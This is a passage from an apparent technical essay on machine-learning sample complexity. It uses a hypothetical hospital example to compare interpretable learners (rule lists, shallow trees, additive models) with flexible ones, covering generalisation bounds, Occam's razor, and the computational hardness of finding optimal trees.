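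Large networks often break this rule. Wilson reports an experiment with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. As the layers became wider, the test loss fell, rose, then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Wilson traces this pattern to work from 1989 and notes that researchers have also found it outside neural networks, in random forests, which average many decision trees.

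Suppose we fit a linear regression to 100 examples with d independent, normally distributed features, each with variance 1. The label is the first feature plus noise, also with variance 1. With more than 100 features, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the learner returns the set with the smallest sum of squares. The expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable error from noise, is exactly d/(99 − d) for d below 99 and 1 − 100/d + 100/(d − 101) for d above 101.

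| Number of features | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |

With about 100 features, a model can barely fit all 100 noisy labels, and doing so takes huge weights. With 1,000 features, many models fit the labels exactly, and the one with the smallest weights is much less extreme. Going from 98 features to 1,000 cuts the error by a factor of almost 100 with no extra examples, so a learner with more parameters does not always need more examples.

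But an excess error of 1.0 is no better than always predicting zero, and the model with one feature has an error of 0.01. The second descent here only reverses the rise in error near the peak. Error can fall much further when the extra features are informative. In Wilson's own linear example, every feature is the label plus some noise, so a model with more features can average out more of the noise.

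### Benign overfitting

Sometimes a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Zhang and colleagues drew attention to this in 2016 by showing that image-recognition networks that predicted well after training on real labels could also fit completely random ones. Wilson used a Gaussian process, a much older method that predicts from the similarity between cases, to repeat the part of their experiment in which only some labels were wrong. It fitted every label, including the wrong ones, in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Its predictions on new photographs were still reasonable but got steadily worse as the number of wrong labels grew.

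A change to the regression example shows how this can happen. We keep the useful feature and add a million irrelevant ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. The learner again returns the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Using the useful feature adds little to that sum, because a moderate weight on it explains much of the variation in the labels. The irrelevant features fit the remaining noise. Each patient has a nearly unique pattern of values on these features, so a correction that fits one patient's noise hardly affects the prediction for anyone else.

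The excess error is about 0.01, the same as for a regression on the useful feature alone. This model has 10,000 times as many parameters as examples and makes no errors on the training data, yet it needs no more examples than the one-feature model. If the irrelevant features had a standard deviation of 1, the excess error would be about 1.0 with the same number of parameters. The flexible learner does well in the first case because its bias towards small weights happens to favour the useful feature.

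These examples undermine the argument from class size. A class that can fit any labelling of the training data has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of examples, so the VC bounds guarantee nothing, whether the labels are real or random. The weighted bound can be lower for real labels than for random ones. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, calculated it for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the real labels, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 58.2%. After they shuffled the labels, a network that fitted them took more bits to describe than the training data did, and the bound rose to 100%.

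### Guarantees for large networks

To apply the bound to a network, researchers compress the trained network and use the compressed file's size in bits as the description length. A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Naive counts give vacuous bounds for large networks because these networks have millions or billions of weights, so researchers look for shorter descriptions.

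Lotfi and colleagues trained the weights only along a limited number of randomly chosen directions, then rounded the results to a few possible values. This reduced a network for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, to 46 kilobytes. The previous best bound for ImageNet came from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which used a network compressed to 358 kilobytes.

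Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for them, treating each document as one example. These bounds required compressing the models so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted each token as an example instead. This gave 1.2 trillion examples, enough for non-vacuous bounds on Meta's LLaMA2 models with each weight rounded to two bits.

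| Year | Task | Guaranteed error at most | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ImageNet | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| 2022 | ImageNet | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 90% |
| 2024 | Next token, LLaMA2 with 7 billion weights | 47.5% | 99.99% |
| 2024 | Next token, LLaMA2 with 70 billion weights | 58.3% | 99.99% |

The last two guarantees cover only new next tokens after the passages already in the sample, not new passages.

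More recent work bounds the loss in nats per token, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between training loss and guaranteed loss at about 1.8 nats for a typical language model. The training loss was about 2 nats, and random guessing would give about 11.

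Qiu, Finzi and colleagues give the best current bounds in *Requential Coding* (July 2026). They train a "student" model on text that it generates itself. At each step the student produces many candidate batches, and a "teacher" model trained on real text picks one for the student to learn from. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the list of picks can rebuild the trained student exactly, so the list serves as its description. The list is short because each pick takes few bits to record when the student and teacher nearly agree.

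A student with 247 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time has a gap of 0.26 nats, while random guessing would give a loss of about 4.6. This gap is not directly comparable with the 1.8 nats, because characters are easier to guess than tokens. Qiu and colleagues also trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion characters. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 nats to 1.38. Larger models also had shorter descriptions than smaller ones that reached the same loss. This strongly supports Wilson's view, because training with a larger hypothesis class produced a simpler hypothesis.

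### Does training return simple hypotheses?

The bound is useful only if training returns a hypothesis with a high prior probability. Wilson argues that simple hypotheses fill most of the space of possible weights, so almost any search will find one. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. These networks predicted new cases about as well as networks trained in the usual way. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar tendency toward simplicity in the language model GPT-2. Before training, when its weights were still random, it produced simple repeating sequences far more often than irregular ones.

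But a hypothesis can be simple in one sense and complicated in another. The fully connected networks of the previous section also have a soft preference for simple hypotheses, yet they need many more examples than a sparse learner when only a few of many features matter. A general tendency towards short programs does not guarantee that training will favour rules about a few measurements, which is what matters for a hospital.

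The second difficulty is that a non-vacuous bound can still be far from the measured error. Well-trained networks misclassify only about 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, while the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 58.2%. Wilson quotes a much tighter bound of 16.6% from the same 2022 paper, but for that one Lotfi and colleagues chose the prior by training a network on part of the data. They note that this bound is little more than a test on held-out photographs and does not explain why the network learned well. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

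Loose bounds can also rank models wrongly. The 2024 guarantee is worse for the larger LLaMA2 model, even though its training loss was lower. Description length may still be a good relative measure. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a description-length measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Many of the guarantees also hold only for a compressed or otherwise altered model, not the one people use. In the work of Qiu and colleagues, for example, they cover the student model but not the teacher. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) obtain a guarantee for the original model by proving a bound for a simpler stand-in and adding the rate at which the two models disagree on unlabelled data.

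The bounds are weakest for small samples, where the case for interpretable learners is supposed to be strongest. The smallest network that Lotfi and colleagues produced in 2022 recognises handwritten digits and takes up about 3,000 bits. By the formula above, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 takes about 104,000 examples for this network and about 980 for a three-rule list. Both figures are only upper bounds on the number needed, but a hospital with 200 records gets no assurance about a neural network from this theory.

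Goldblum and colleagues suggest that a practitioner can try many learners and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Their formula shows that this is safe with plenty of data. After choosing among 100 million models on 20,000 held-out cases, the true error exceeds the measured one by at most 2.4 percentage points, with 99% probability. But if the hospital holds out 50 of its 200 records to choose between a rule list and a boosted ensemble, the same formula allows a gap of 19 points, even at 95% probability. The two learners in the invented example differed by only two points.

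## The view that fit to the target matters, not readability

On the third view, a learner needs few examples when its assumptions fit the target, whether or not people can understand its models. On the first two views, it needs few examples because of simplicity, either of the hypothesis class or of the hypothesis that training returns.

### Interpretability as a constraint

Dziugaite and colleagues study the disadvantages of requiring interpretability without defining the term. Let H be the class of hypotheses a learner would search without this requirement, and suppose someone has judged each one to be interpretable or not. The interpretable hypotheses form a subset, H_I. Requiring interpretability then means performing empirical risk minimisation over H_I instead of H.

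The judgement can depend on the task and the audience. H_I might contain trees below a certain depth, networks without a hidden layer, or image classifiers that rely on parts of the image that a human panel finds sensible. But the judgement must not depend on the training examples. If a hospital calls a rule sensible because it agrees with the 200 training records, the analysis no longer applies.

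Restricting the learner to H_I, a subset of H, cannot improve the best available hypothesis, so the approximation error rises or stays the same. The largest gap between empirical and true risk cannot grow, so the usual upper bound on the estimation error falls or stays the same. The restriction lowers the true risk when the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises. In the invented hospital example, this happens with up to about 345 training examples.

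Dziugaite and colleagues then note that there is little estimation error to remove, whatever the population, if the hospital has far more records than the VC dimension of H. In that case, restricting the learner to H_I makes no difference if H_I contains a hypothesis about as good as the best in H, and otherwise reduces accuracy.

With fewer records, the answer depends on the population. If nearly all the patients over 80 live alone and hardly any younger ones do, then "over 80" and "lives alone" are almost the same rule. A class with many such near-duplicates is effectively smaller than its VC dimension suggests, so restricting it gains little. The gain is also small if requiring interpretability excludes few hypotheses, as the panel's verdict on image classifiers might.

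### A poorly fitting class can also learn more slowly

Restricting the class can even increase the estimation error. In general, the bound on this error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the capacity of the class, for example its VC dimension, and n is the number of examples. If some hypothesis in the class makes almost no errors, the bound can shrink much faster, in proportion to C/n. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that restricting H to H_I may reduce C but lose the faster rate, because H_I may not contain such an accurate hypothesis.

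The bounds for the hospital show how large this effect can be. Suppose that some tree of depth three labels every patient correctly but no three-rule list does. With ε and δ both 0.05, a learner that searches the trees needs at most 719 examples to get its risk down to 5%. For a learner that searches the lists, the bound is about 16,200 examples, and these only bring its risk within five percentage points of the best list's, which might be 15%. The bound for the lists is more than 20 times higher even though there are 12 million times as many trees as lists.

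The disadvantage arises because, as with noisy labels, every list makes mistakes and the learner has to compare error rates. Both figures are upper bounds, and the disadvantage shrinks as the best list gets closer to perfect. It also mostly disappears if the outcomes are noisy, because then no tree is perfect either. Return to hospital is probably noisy in this way, so the hospital should worry more about the approximation error.

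### Small classes that nobody can read

The finite-class bound depends on the number of hypotheses and not on whether anyone can read them, as the example of 16 million random networks showed. If the hospital fixes only 1,000 such networks in advance, and ε and δ are both 0.05, the bound is (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/0.05 = 198.1, so 199 examples are enough. That is about half the figure for three-rule lists.

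But probably none of these networks is accurate. If their predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, each network is right about half the time. The luckiest of the 1,000 would label about 123 of the 200 records correctly, but only about half of new patients. The hospital would find this out, because for a class and sample of this size the noisy version of the bound limits the gap between empirical and true risk to 16 points. An empirical risk of 38% therefore means a true risk of at least 22%. So a small class guarantees that the hospital can roughly judge how accurate its chosen network is, even though the class may not contain a useful one.

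The same predictor can also be readable in one form and unreadable in another. For example, a neural network can make the same predictions as a three-rule list. A learner restricted to networks that match such lists would need the same number of examples as one restricted to the lists themselves, because its errors depend only on its predictions.

Conversely, a class of very short formulas can be too large to learn. The rule "returns if sin(αx) is positive", where x is one measurement and α is the only number to learn, has infinite VC dimension. Take three patients with x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Setting α = 1,011π makes the sine negative for the first patient, positive for the second and negative for the third. The tens digit of 1,011 sets the label at x = 0.1, the hundreds digit at 0.01 and the thousands digit at 0.001, with 1 for negative and 0 for positive. More patients only require more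 digits, so one number can store any set of labels.

### Does learning theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Blumer and colleagues named their 1987 paper after it and presented their theorem as support for it. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether the theorem supports the principle.

Judea Pearl had already proved similar results in 1978 but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility", because any other set of hypotheses of the same size would have given him the same results.

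In 1999, Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor, as Sterkenburg (2023) recounts in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Domingos accepted the first, which recommends simpler hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second, which he rejected, holds that if two hypotheses have the same training error, the simpler one will probably have the lower true error. The theorem shows only that if we choose a small set of hypotheses in advance, and one of them happens to fit the data, it will probably predict well. It gives no basis for choosing one small set over another.

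Domingos also relied on no-free-lunch theorems like Wolpert's, which imply that every learner does badly on some targets that another learner handles well. Suppose there are 400 equally common kinds of patient, and a binary label depends only on the kind. A sample of 200 records covers at most half of the kinds. Averaged over all possible labellings, any learner gets half of the unseen kinds wrong, so its average risk is at least 25%. There must be at least one labelling on which its expected risk is 25% or more, yet a learner that always predicted that labelling would make no errors on it. This applies to rule lists, boosted ensembles and neural networks. So for every problem where the simpler of two hypotheses is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is.

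*Beyond Occam's Razor* adds the practical objection that methods that deliberately produce more complex models usually predicted better in the experiments of the time. It attributes this largely to the razor not accounting for how a program searches. Judging a hypothesis by its complexity amounts to assuming that the program searched the whole class of hypotheses, when it may have searched only a small part.

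In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Herrmann proved a parallel theorem for a learner that considers only the most complex hypotheses. He argued that if the original theorem justifies preferring simplicity, this one equally justifies preferring complexity.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that the two learners are not equivalent. A description can always be made longer, so there may be no most complex hypothesis. More importantly, a small set of hypotheses is useful only if it contains the target or something close to it. An Occam algorithm can return any hypothesis up to a length limit that is, by definition, at least the length of the target, so its set always includes the target. Someone who picks an equally small set in another way needs to know something about the target to be sure of including it.

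But they agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not show that simpler hypotheses are more credible. In their view, simplicity is just a convenient order for searching. No description has a length below zero, so a learner can start with the shortest and raise the limit until it reaches the target. Any other whole-number ranking with a lowest value would work in principle. They also cite a partial converse of the theorem, by which, for many kinds of hypothesis, an Occam algorithm exists if any fast learner does. Starting with short descriptions is therefore a reasonable default for someone who knows little about the target, though perhaps not the most efficient choice.

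Sterkenburg accepts much of this criticism but still defends a version of the razor. He argues that simplicity is a property of classes of hypotheses, not of single hypotheses, and is measured by the VC dimension. The VC bounds get stronger as this dimension falls, so anyone who wants a guarantee of finding nearly the best hypothesis in the class has a reason to choose the simplest class that their knowledge of the problem allows. The guarantee is relative to the class, so it does not ensure a good hypothesis if the class contains none.

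In a sequel on regularisation, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to learners that search several classes at once and penalise the more complex ones more heavily. The hospital's bounds show the benefits and drawbacks of such a preference. Suppose the labels have no noise, and the learner returns a three-rule list if one is consistent with the records and a tree of depth three otherwise. We give half of the prior weight to the lists and half to the trees, which adds (ln 2)/ε to each bound.

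| Simplest hypothesis that is always right | Examples with no preference | Examples if lists come first |
|---|---|---|
| A three-rule list | 719 | 406 |
| A tree of depth three | 719 | 733 |

The preference for lists saves 313 examples if a list is right and adds 14 if only a tree is. In 2022, Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues proved more generally that a learner that prefers the simpler class has a better bound when the truth lies in that class and a worse one when it lies in the complex class. They concluded that a preference for simplicity can slow learning. Sterkenburg thinks this conclusion may go too far, because a worse upper bound does not prove that learning is slower.

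This seems to make the razor circular, because preferring simplicity helps only if the truth is simple. John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for specific facts about the problem. Sterkenburg replies that preferring simple classes is a method, not a claim about the world. Some classes are so rich that plain empirical risk minimisation has no guarantee. A learner can regain a guarantee by using an ordered series of simpler classes and a penalty for complexity, and this guarantee holds whether or not the truth is simple. Sterkenburg admits that he has not proved that only methods of this kind can have such guarantees.

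The figures in the table partly support his reply, since the learner might need 14 more examples but could need 313 fewer. However, the figures would be the same if the hospital put any other 16 million trees first. If every tree were equally likely to be the right one, the chance of finding it among those 16 million would be about one in 12 million. Putting short lists first makes sense only because we expect real patients to follow short lists more often than arbitrary trees. So the theory gives the hospital a reason to rank the trees, but the hospital has to use what it knows about patients to choose the ranking.

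### Trees on additive targets

Small trees and additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, are both readable. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) proved in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* that the two can need vastly different numbers of examples, which suggests that readability itself isn't what saves examples.

They consider targets of the form

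y = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_s(x_s) + noise

where s is the number of relevant features. For example, a patient's length of stay might depend on age and blood pressure, with each year of age adding the same amount whatever the blood pressure. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free part of y.

Their theorem covers trees that split on one feature at a time and predict the average outcome of the training examples in each leaf. The trees are "honest": one set of examples determines the splits and a separate set determines the averages. If the s contributions are smooth and none is completely flat, the error of such a tree cannot shrink faster than order n^(−2/(s+2)). This holds even if someone who knows the true function chooses the splits, so a better search for splits could not beat this rate.

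The best additive learners reach an error of order s/n^(2/3). Finding the s relevant features among all d adds an error of order s·log(d/s)/n, which soon becomes the smaller term as n grows.

The following sketch, which leaves out constants, shows where the tree's rate comes from:

1. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and each leaf has width w along every relevant feature. The target varies within a leaf, which contributes an error of about s·w².
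2. Covering every combination of values takes (1/w)^s leaves. Each leaf's average is noisy, and Tan and colleagues show that this part of the error grows in proportion to the number of leaves divided by n. It is therefore about 1/(n·w^s).
3. Narrower leaves reduce the first error but increase the second. The two balance when w is about n^(−1/(s+2)), which gives a total error of order n^(−2/(s+2)).

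An additive learner can divide each feature's range into intervals of width w and estimate one contribution for each interval. It then estimates only s/w numbers, so noise adds about s/(n·w) to its error. This balances the error from treating each contribution as constant within an interval when w is about n^(−1/3), which gives a total error of about s/n^(2/3).

With ten relevant features, cutting each range in half produces 1,024 leaves for the tree but only 20 intervals for the additive learner. Given 10,240 examples, the tree has about 10 for each leaf, while the additive learner has about 5,120 for each interval. Age has the same effect in every leaf, but the tree has to learn it separately in each one, because each leaf's prediction uses only the examples in that leaf.

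For s = 10, the tree's error falls as n^(−1/6) and the additive learner's as n^(−2/3). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a million times as much data for the tree, but only about 32 times as much for the additive learner.

| Relevant features | Extra data to cut a tree's error tenfold | Extra data to cut an additive learner's error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 32 times |
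| 3 | 316 times | 32 times |
| 5 | about 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,000,000 times | 32 times |

With one relevant feature, the tree loses nothing. Its disadvantage comes from having to cover combinations of features that do not interact.

These rates assume that the tree can keep adding leaves as the data grow, but a tree that people can read has to stay small. Suppose the target is the sum of ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best tree of depth three then explains 22.5% of the variation in the target, however much data it has. A tree of depth ten, with 1,024 leaves, explains at most 75%, while a score with ten terms explains all of it.

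Tan and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered. They grew honest trees with CART, using separate examples for the splits and the averages, and the error fell almost as fast as the theorem allows. Ordinary CART uses the same examples for both, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it improved at a similar rate. Random forests improved much faster, but still more slowly than the best additive learners can in theory. So on these targets the black-box forest learned faster than the readable tree, and a readable additive model could have learned faster than both.

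A tree can also fit the target better than a points score does. Suppose patients return if they live alone or have diabetes, but not if both are true. A tree with four leaves can represent this rule exactly, while a points score for the two features can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, the score will be wrong for at least 25% of patients, however much data it is trained on.

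The theorem applies to numerical outcomes and describes how fast the error falls as the data grow. With only 200 records, the constants it leaves out could matter more than the rates. Yes-or-no features are also a different case, because a finite tree can represent the target exactly, though it may need 1,024 leaves if ten such features each add something to the outcome.

### What divides the three views

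Supporters of all three views can accept dividing a learner's error into approximation, estimation and optimisation error, but they disagree about how large each part is in practice.

The bounds for small classes assume that the learner finds the best hypothesis in the class, or at least a consistent one, which can be very hard. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a kind of short logical formula that is easy to learn if the program can output a longer kind of formula, but that no fast program can learn, under a standard assumption, if it must output the short kind. If programs often miss the best short list or tree, optimisation error may cancel the saving in estimation error.

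It is also unclear how often a small readable class contains a good hypothesis. Goldblum and colleagues found that real labels are usually far from random, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider it an open question why the data people care about are so simple. Noise might also help readable models, because a short rule may do about as well as anything else when nobody can predict the outcome very accurately.

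Comparing learning curves is a more direct test. If small hypothesis classes generally reduce the number of examples needed, readable learners should perform best on most datasets when data are scarce. If flexible learners need no more examples, boosted ensembles or neural networks should do at least as well at every sample size. If only fit matters, the best learner should change with the target, and readable learners should differ from one another as much as they differ from black boxes.

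A learner can also get its assumptions from data instead of from its designers. A network trained on many other tables may have learned which kinds of target are common, so it might need very few examples of a new target and still be unreadable. As with the features learned on photographs, how it compares with an interpretable learner depends on whether we count the examples from its earlier training.

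## Can the best small rule or tree be found?

The bounds for small hypothesis classes count examples but not computing time, and the two grow at very different rates. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *The computational complexity of learning*, point out that the time needed to try every hypothesis grows in proportion to the size of the class, while the number of examples grows only with its logarithm. Suppose the hospital has 50 yes-or-no features and a program that checks a million hypotheses per second. With ε and δ both 0.05 and no noise, the figures are:

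| Hypothesis class | Hypotheses | Examples needed | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of three one-condition rules | 16 million | 392 | 16 seconds |
| Full tree of depth three | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 719 | about 6 years |
| Full tree of depth four | 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,456 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ years |

Increasing a tree's depth from three to four doubles the number of examples needed but multiplies the search time by 10¹⁶. A hospital with enough records to choose the best tree of depth four would still need a much faster way to find it.

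Probably no method can find the best tree quickly on every dataset. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard. If a program could always do it in time that grew only polynomially with the size of the problem, we could also quickly solve thousands of other problems, in scheduling and routing for example, for which no one has found a fast method. According to Balcan and Sharma (2024) in *Learning accurate and interpretable tree-based models*, fast programs probably can't always find even an approximately optimal tree. But these results concern the hardest datasets and trees of any size, so they don't rule out a program that is fast when the tree is small enough to read.

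### A short formula that is hard to find

Sometimes a learner can avoid a hard search by returning a longer hypothesis. The standard example is the three-term DNF formula (DNF stands for "disjunctive normal form"). It consists of three sets of conditions, called terms, and predicts "yes" for anyone who meets every condition in at least one of them. For instance, a patient returns if they

- live alone and have diabetes, or
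- are over 80 and not on insulin, or
- had two or more admissions last year.

Each term is a conjunction of any length, so with d features there are 3^d possible terms and at most 3^(3d) formulas. With 50 features, the finite-class bound is 3,356 examples.

Yet no fast program can learn these formulas if it must return a three-term formula, even when the labels contain no noise. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz state this result, and Kearns and Vazirani prove it in their textbook. The proof starts from a colouring problem. We have some points, with lines joining certain pairs, and want to colour each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is NP-hard, and we can turn it into a learning problem with one feature for each point:

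1. For each point, we add a record with the label "yes" in which only that point's feature is false.
2. For each line, we add a record with the label "no" in which only the features of its two end points are false.
3. If a valid colouring exists, a three-term formula fits all the records. Its red term requires the feature of every point that is not red, and the other two terms work the same way. A red point's record meets the red term. A line's record meets no term, because its end points are never both the same colour.
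4. Conversely, if a three-term formula fits all the records, we can colour each point according to a term that its record meets. If two joined points met the same term, that term could not depend on either point's feature. The line's record would then meet it too, although its label is "no".

A fast learner that could find a formula with no errors on these records would therefore solve the colouring problem. No such learner exists, even among those that make random choices, unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised programs could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Hardly any computer scientists believe that RP = NP.

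The learner can avoid this problem by multiplying the formula out. For example, "(a and b) or (c and d)" is the same as "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". Similarly, every three-term formula equals a list of clauses that must all hold, each with at most three alternatives. With 50 features there are 161,800 such clauses. The learner starts with all of them and deletes each one that some returning patient violates, which takes a computer very little time. Every clause of the true formula survives, so the remaining list makes no errors on the training records.

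But the learner now chooses from 2^161,800 possible lists, and the bound rises from 3,356 examples to about 2.2 million. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz describe a similar method with linear scores over triples of conditions, which needs on the order of d³/ε examples. The learned list is also much harder to read, because three terms of four conditions each become 64 clauses when multiplied out, and the learner usually keeps many more.

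Both figures are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, the example shows that a small class may reduce the number of examples needed only if the learner has unlimited computing time. A hospital with many records and an ordinary computer would do better with the larger, less readable class.

### How a greedy tree goes wrong

Most programs that grow trees don't attempt a full search. CART looks at one split at a time and measures how mixed the outcomes are in each resulting group. If a share p of a group's patients return, the group's Gini impurity is

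1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A group's impurity is 0 when all its patients have the same outcome and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. CART tries every available split, averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by size, and keeps the split with the lowest average. It then repeats the process inside each group and never revises an earlier split.

Suppose half of 400 patients return, including 150 of the 200 with several earlier admissions and 50 of the other 200. Splitting on earlier admissions lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.375. CART would probably choose this split.

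The last section described a rule under which patients return if they live alone or have diabetes, but not both. Logicians call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or".

| | No diabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with others | 0 of 100 return | 100 of 100 return |
| Lives alone | 100 of 100 return | 0 of 100 return |

Half of the patients who live alone return, and so do half of those who live with others. Splitting on living alone therefore leaves the impurity at 0.5, and so does splitting on diabetes. But an irrelevant feature, such as being born in an odd month, will usually show some difference by chance. If 108 of 200 patients born in odd months return, against 92 of the other 200, the impurity falls to 0.4968 and CART splits on birth month instead. Living alone and diabetes are each useful only after the tree has split on the other. If CART had split on living alone first, a split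 on diabetes would then have classified every patient correctly.

Tan, whose earlier work showed that trees are inefficient on additive targets, has since studied this problem with other colleagues. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, consider d independent yes-or-no features, each true half of the time. They prove that if the target is XOR and

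n ≤ 2^(δ(d−1)/2 − 2)

then the expected squared error of any greedy tree is at least 1 − δ times the error of always predicting the average. Here δ is any number between 0 and 1. The result holds without noise, for any method of stopping or pruning, and for any splitting rule that scores features one at a time.

The proof compares the tree with one grown on data that lacks one of the two relevant features. The label is unrelated to the remaining features, so this second tree chooses its splits at random. A patient passes through at most about log₂ n + 2 splits on average, so the chance that any of them uses the other relevant feature is at most (log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1). The tree grown on the full data makes the same choices until it picks one of the two relevant features. The chance that a patient's path includes either feature is therefore at most twice this bound, or 2.4% with 1,000 examples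 and 1,000 features.

An exhaustive search doesn't have this problem, because it scores whole trees. The table compares the theorem's result at δ = 0.5 with the finite-class bound for trees of depth two, which can represent XOR exactly.

| Features | Greedy tree has at least half the error of guessing the average | Best depth-two tree has a risk of at most 5%, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
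| 50 | up to about 1,200 examples | from 351 examples |
| 100 | up to about 7 million | from 392 |
| 200 | up to about 240 trillion | from 434 |

The two learners can return the same trees, and the enormous difference comes entirely from how they search.

### The merged-staircase property

Tan and colleagues worked out which other targets cause this failure. If we write "true" as 1 and "false" as −1, every function of yes-or-no features is a sum of products of features, each multiplied by a coefficient. XOR is the single product x₁x₂, up to sign. A function has the merged-staircase property if we can order its products so that each one introduces at most one new feature.

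| Function | Has the property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | yes | each product adds one new feature |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | yes | x₁ comes first, then x₂ |
| x₁x₂ | no | the only product introduces two features at once |

If the target lacks the property, a greedy tree's error stays above a fixed level until the number of examples is exponential in d. If the target has it and the number of relevant features, s, stays fixed, on the order of log d examples are normally enough. An exhaustive search over trees of depth s needs on the order of log d examples either way.

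"Normally" excludes coefficients that happen to cancel. For instance, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ has the property, but when x₁ is −1 the two middle terms cancel and leave −1 + x₂x₃. If a tree splits on x₁ first, one of its branches is then an XOR problem. This cancellation is rare because a small change in one coefficient removes it.

A greedy tree can also need far more examples than an exhaustive search on targets that it does learn. One such target is an easily read rule that predicts "yes" only if s conditions all hold. Tan and colleagues show that a greedy tree needs at least on the order of 4^s/s examples when the outcomes are noisy, while about 2^s are enough for an exhaustive search, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten conditions, and ignoring constants, that is about 105,000 examples against 1,024. Each condition alone is only weakly related to the outcome, so the greedy tree needs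 many examples to tell the first relevant feature from the irrelevant ones.

However, CART fails completely on XOR only when the features are perfectly balanced. Suppose only 30% of patients have diabetes, whether or not they live alone. Then 70% of those who live alone return, against 30% of the others, so CART has an obvious first split. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are unlikely to have such balanced, independent features. In their simulations, adding the small term 0.02x₁ to the XOR target removed the exponential growth. With noisy outcomes, though, a greedy tree needs at least on the order of 1/α² examples to use an extra term of size α. For α = 0.02 that is about 2,500 examples, so a hospital with 200 records could easily miss the term.

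On XOR, a black-box neural network needs far fewer examples than the usual greedy tree, but more than the best readable tree, found by exhaustive search. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Glasgow that a two-layer network, trained by gradient descent on small batches, learns XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, d. With 1,000 features, and ignoring constants, this means thousands of examples. The theorem for greedy trees gives more than 10⁷⁴, and the exhaustive search needs 530.

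On targets with the merged-staircase property, a greedy tree may need fewer examples than a network. The tree needs on the order of log d examples, and the network would need more if a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues is right. Random forests don't share the network's advantage on XOR, because each of their trees is greedy and the lower bound applies to them too.

Some greedy programs look further ahead, such as Loh's GUIDE, which tests pairs of features before it splits. It can therefore find XOR, but it misses patterns that appear only when three features are combined. Testing all combinations of k features takes time proportional to n·d^k for every split.

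### Searching all the trees

A better way to find the best tree is dynamic programming, which solves each part of a problem once and stores the answer. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method relies on two facts. First, once we fix the top split, we can find the best subtree for each side separately. Second, the same group of patients appears in many trees. For example, splitting on "over 80" and then on "lives alone" produces the same four groups as splitting in the opposite order.

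Let E(D, b) be the fewest errors that a tree of depth b can make on a group of records D. With no splits left, the tree predicts the more common outcome, so E(D, 0) is the number of records with the other one. Otherwise,

E(D, b) = the smallest value, over all features f, of E(D where f is true, b − 1) + E(D where f is false, b − 1)

With 50 features, trees of depth three can produce at most 161,801 different groups of patients, so the program never has to consider all 2 × 10¹⁴ trees one by one. At depth four, there are about 3.8 million groups, compared with 2 × 10³⁰ trees. The program can also abandon a split early. If the best tree so far makes 30 errors and one side of a new split must make at least 31, the program can skip the other side.

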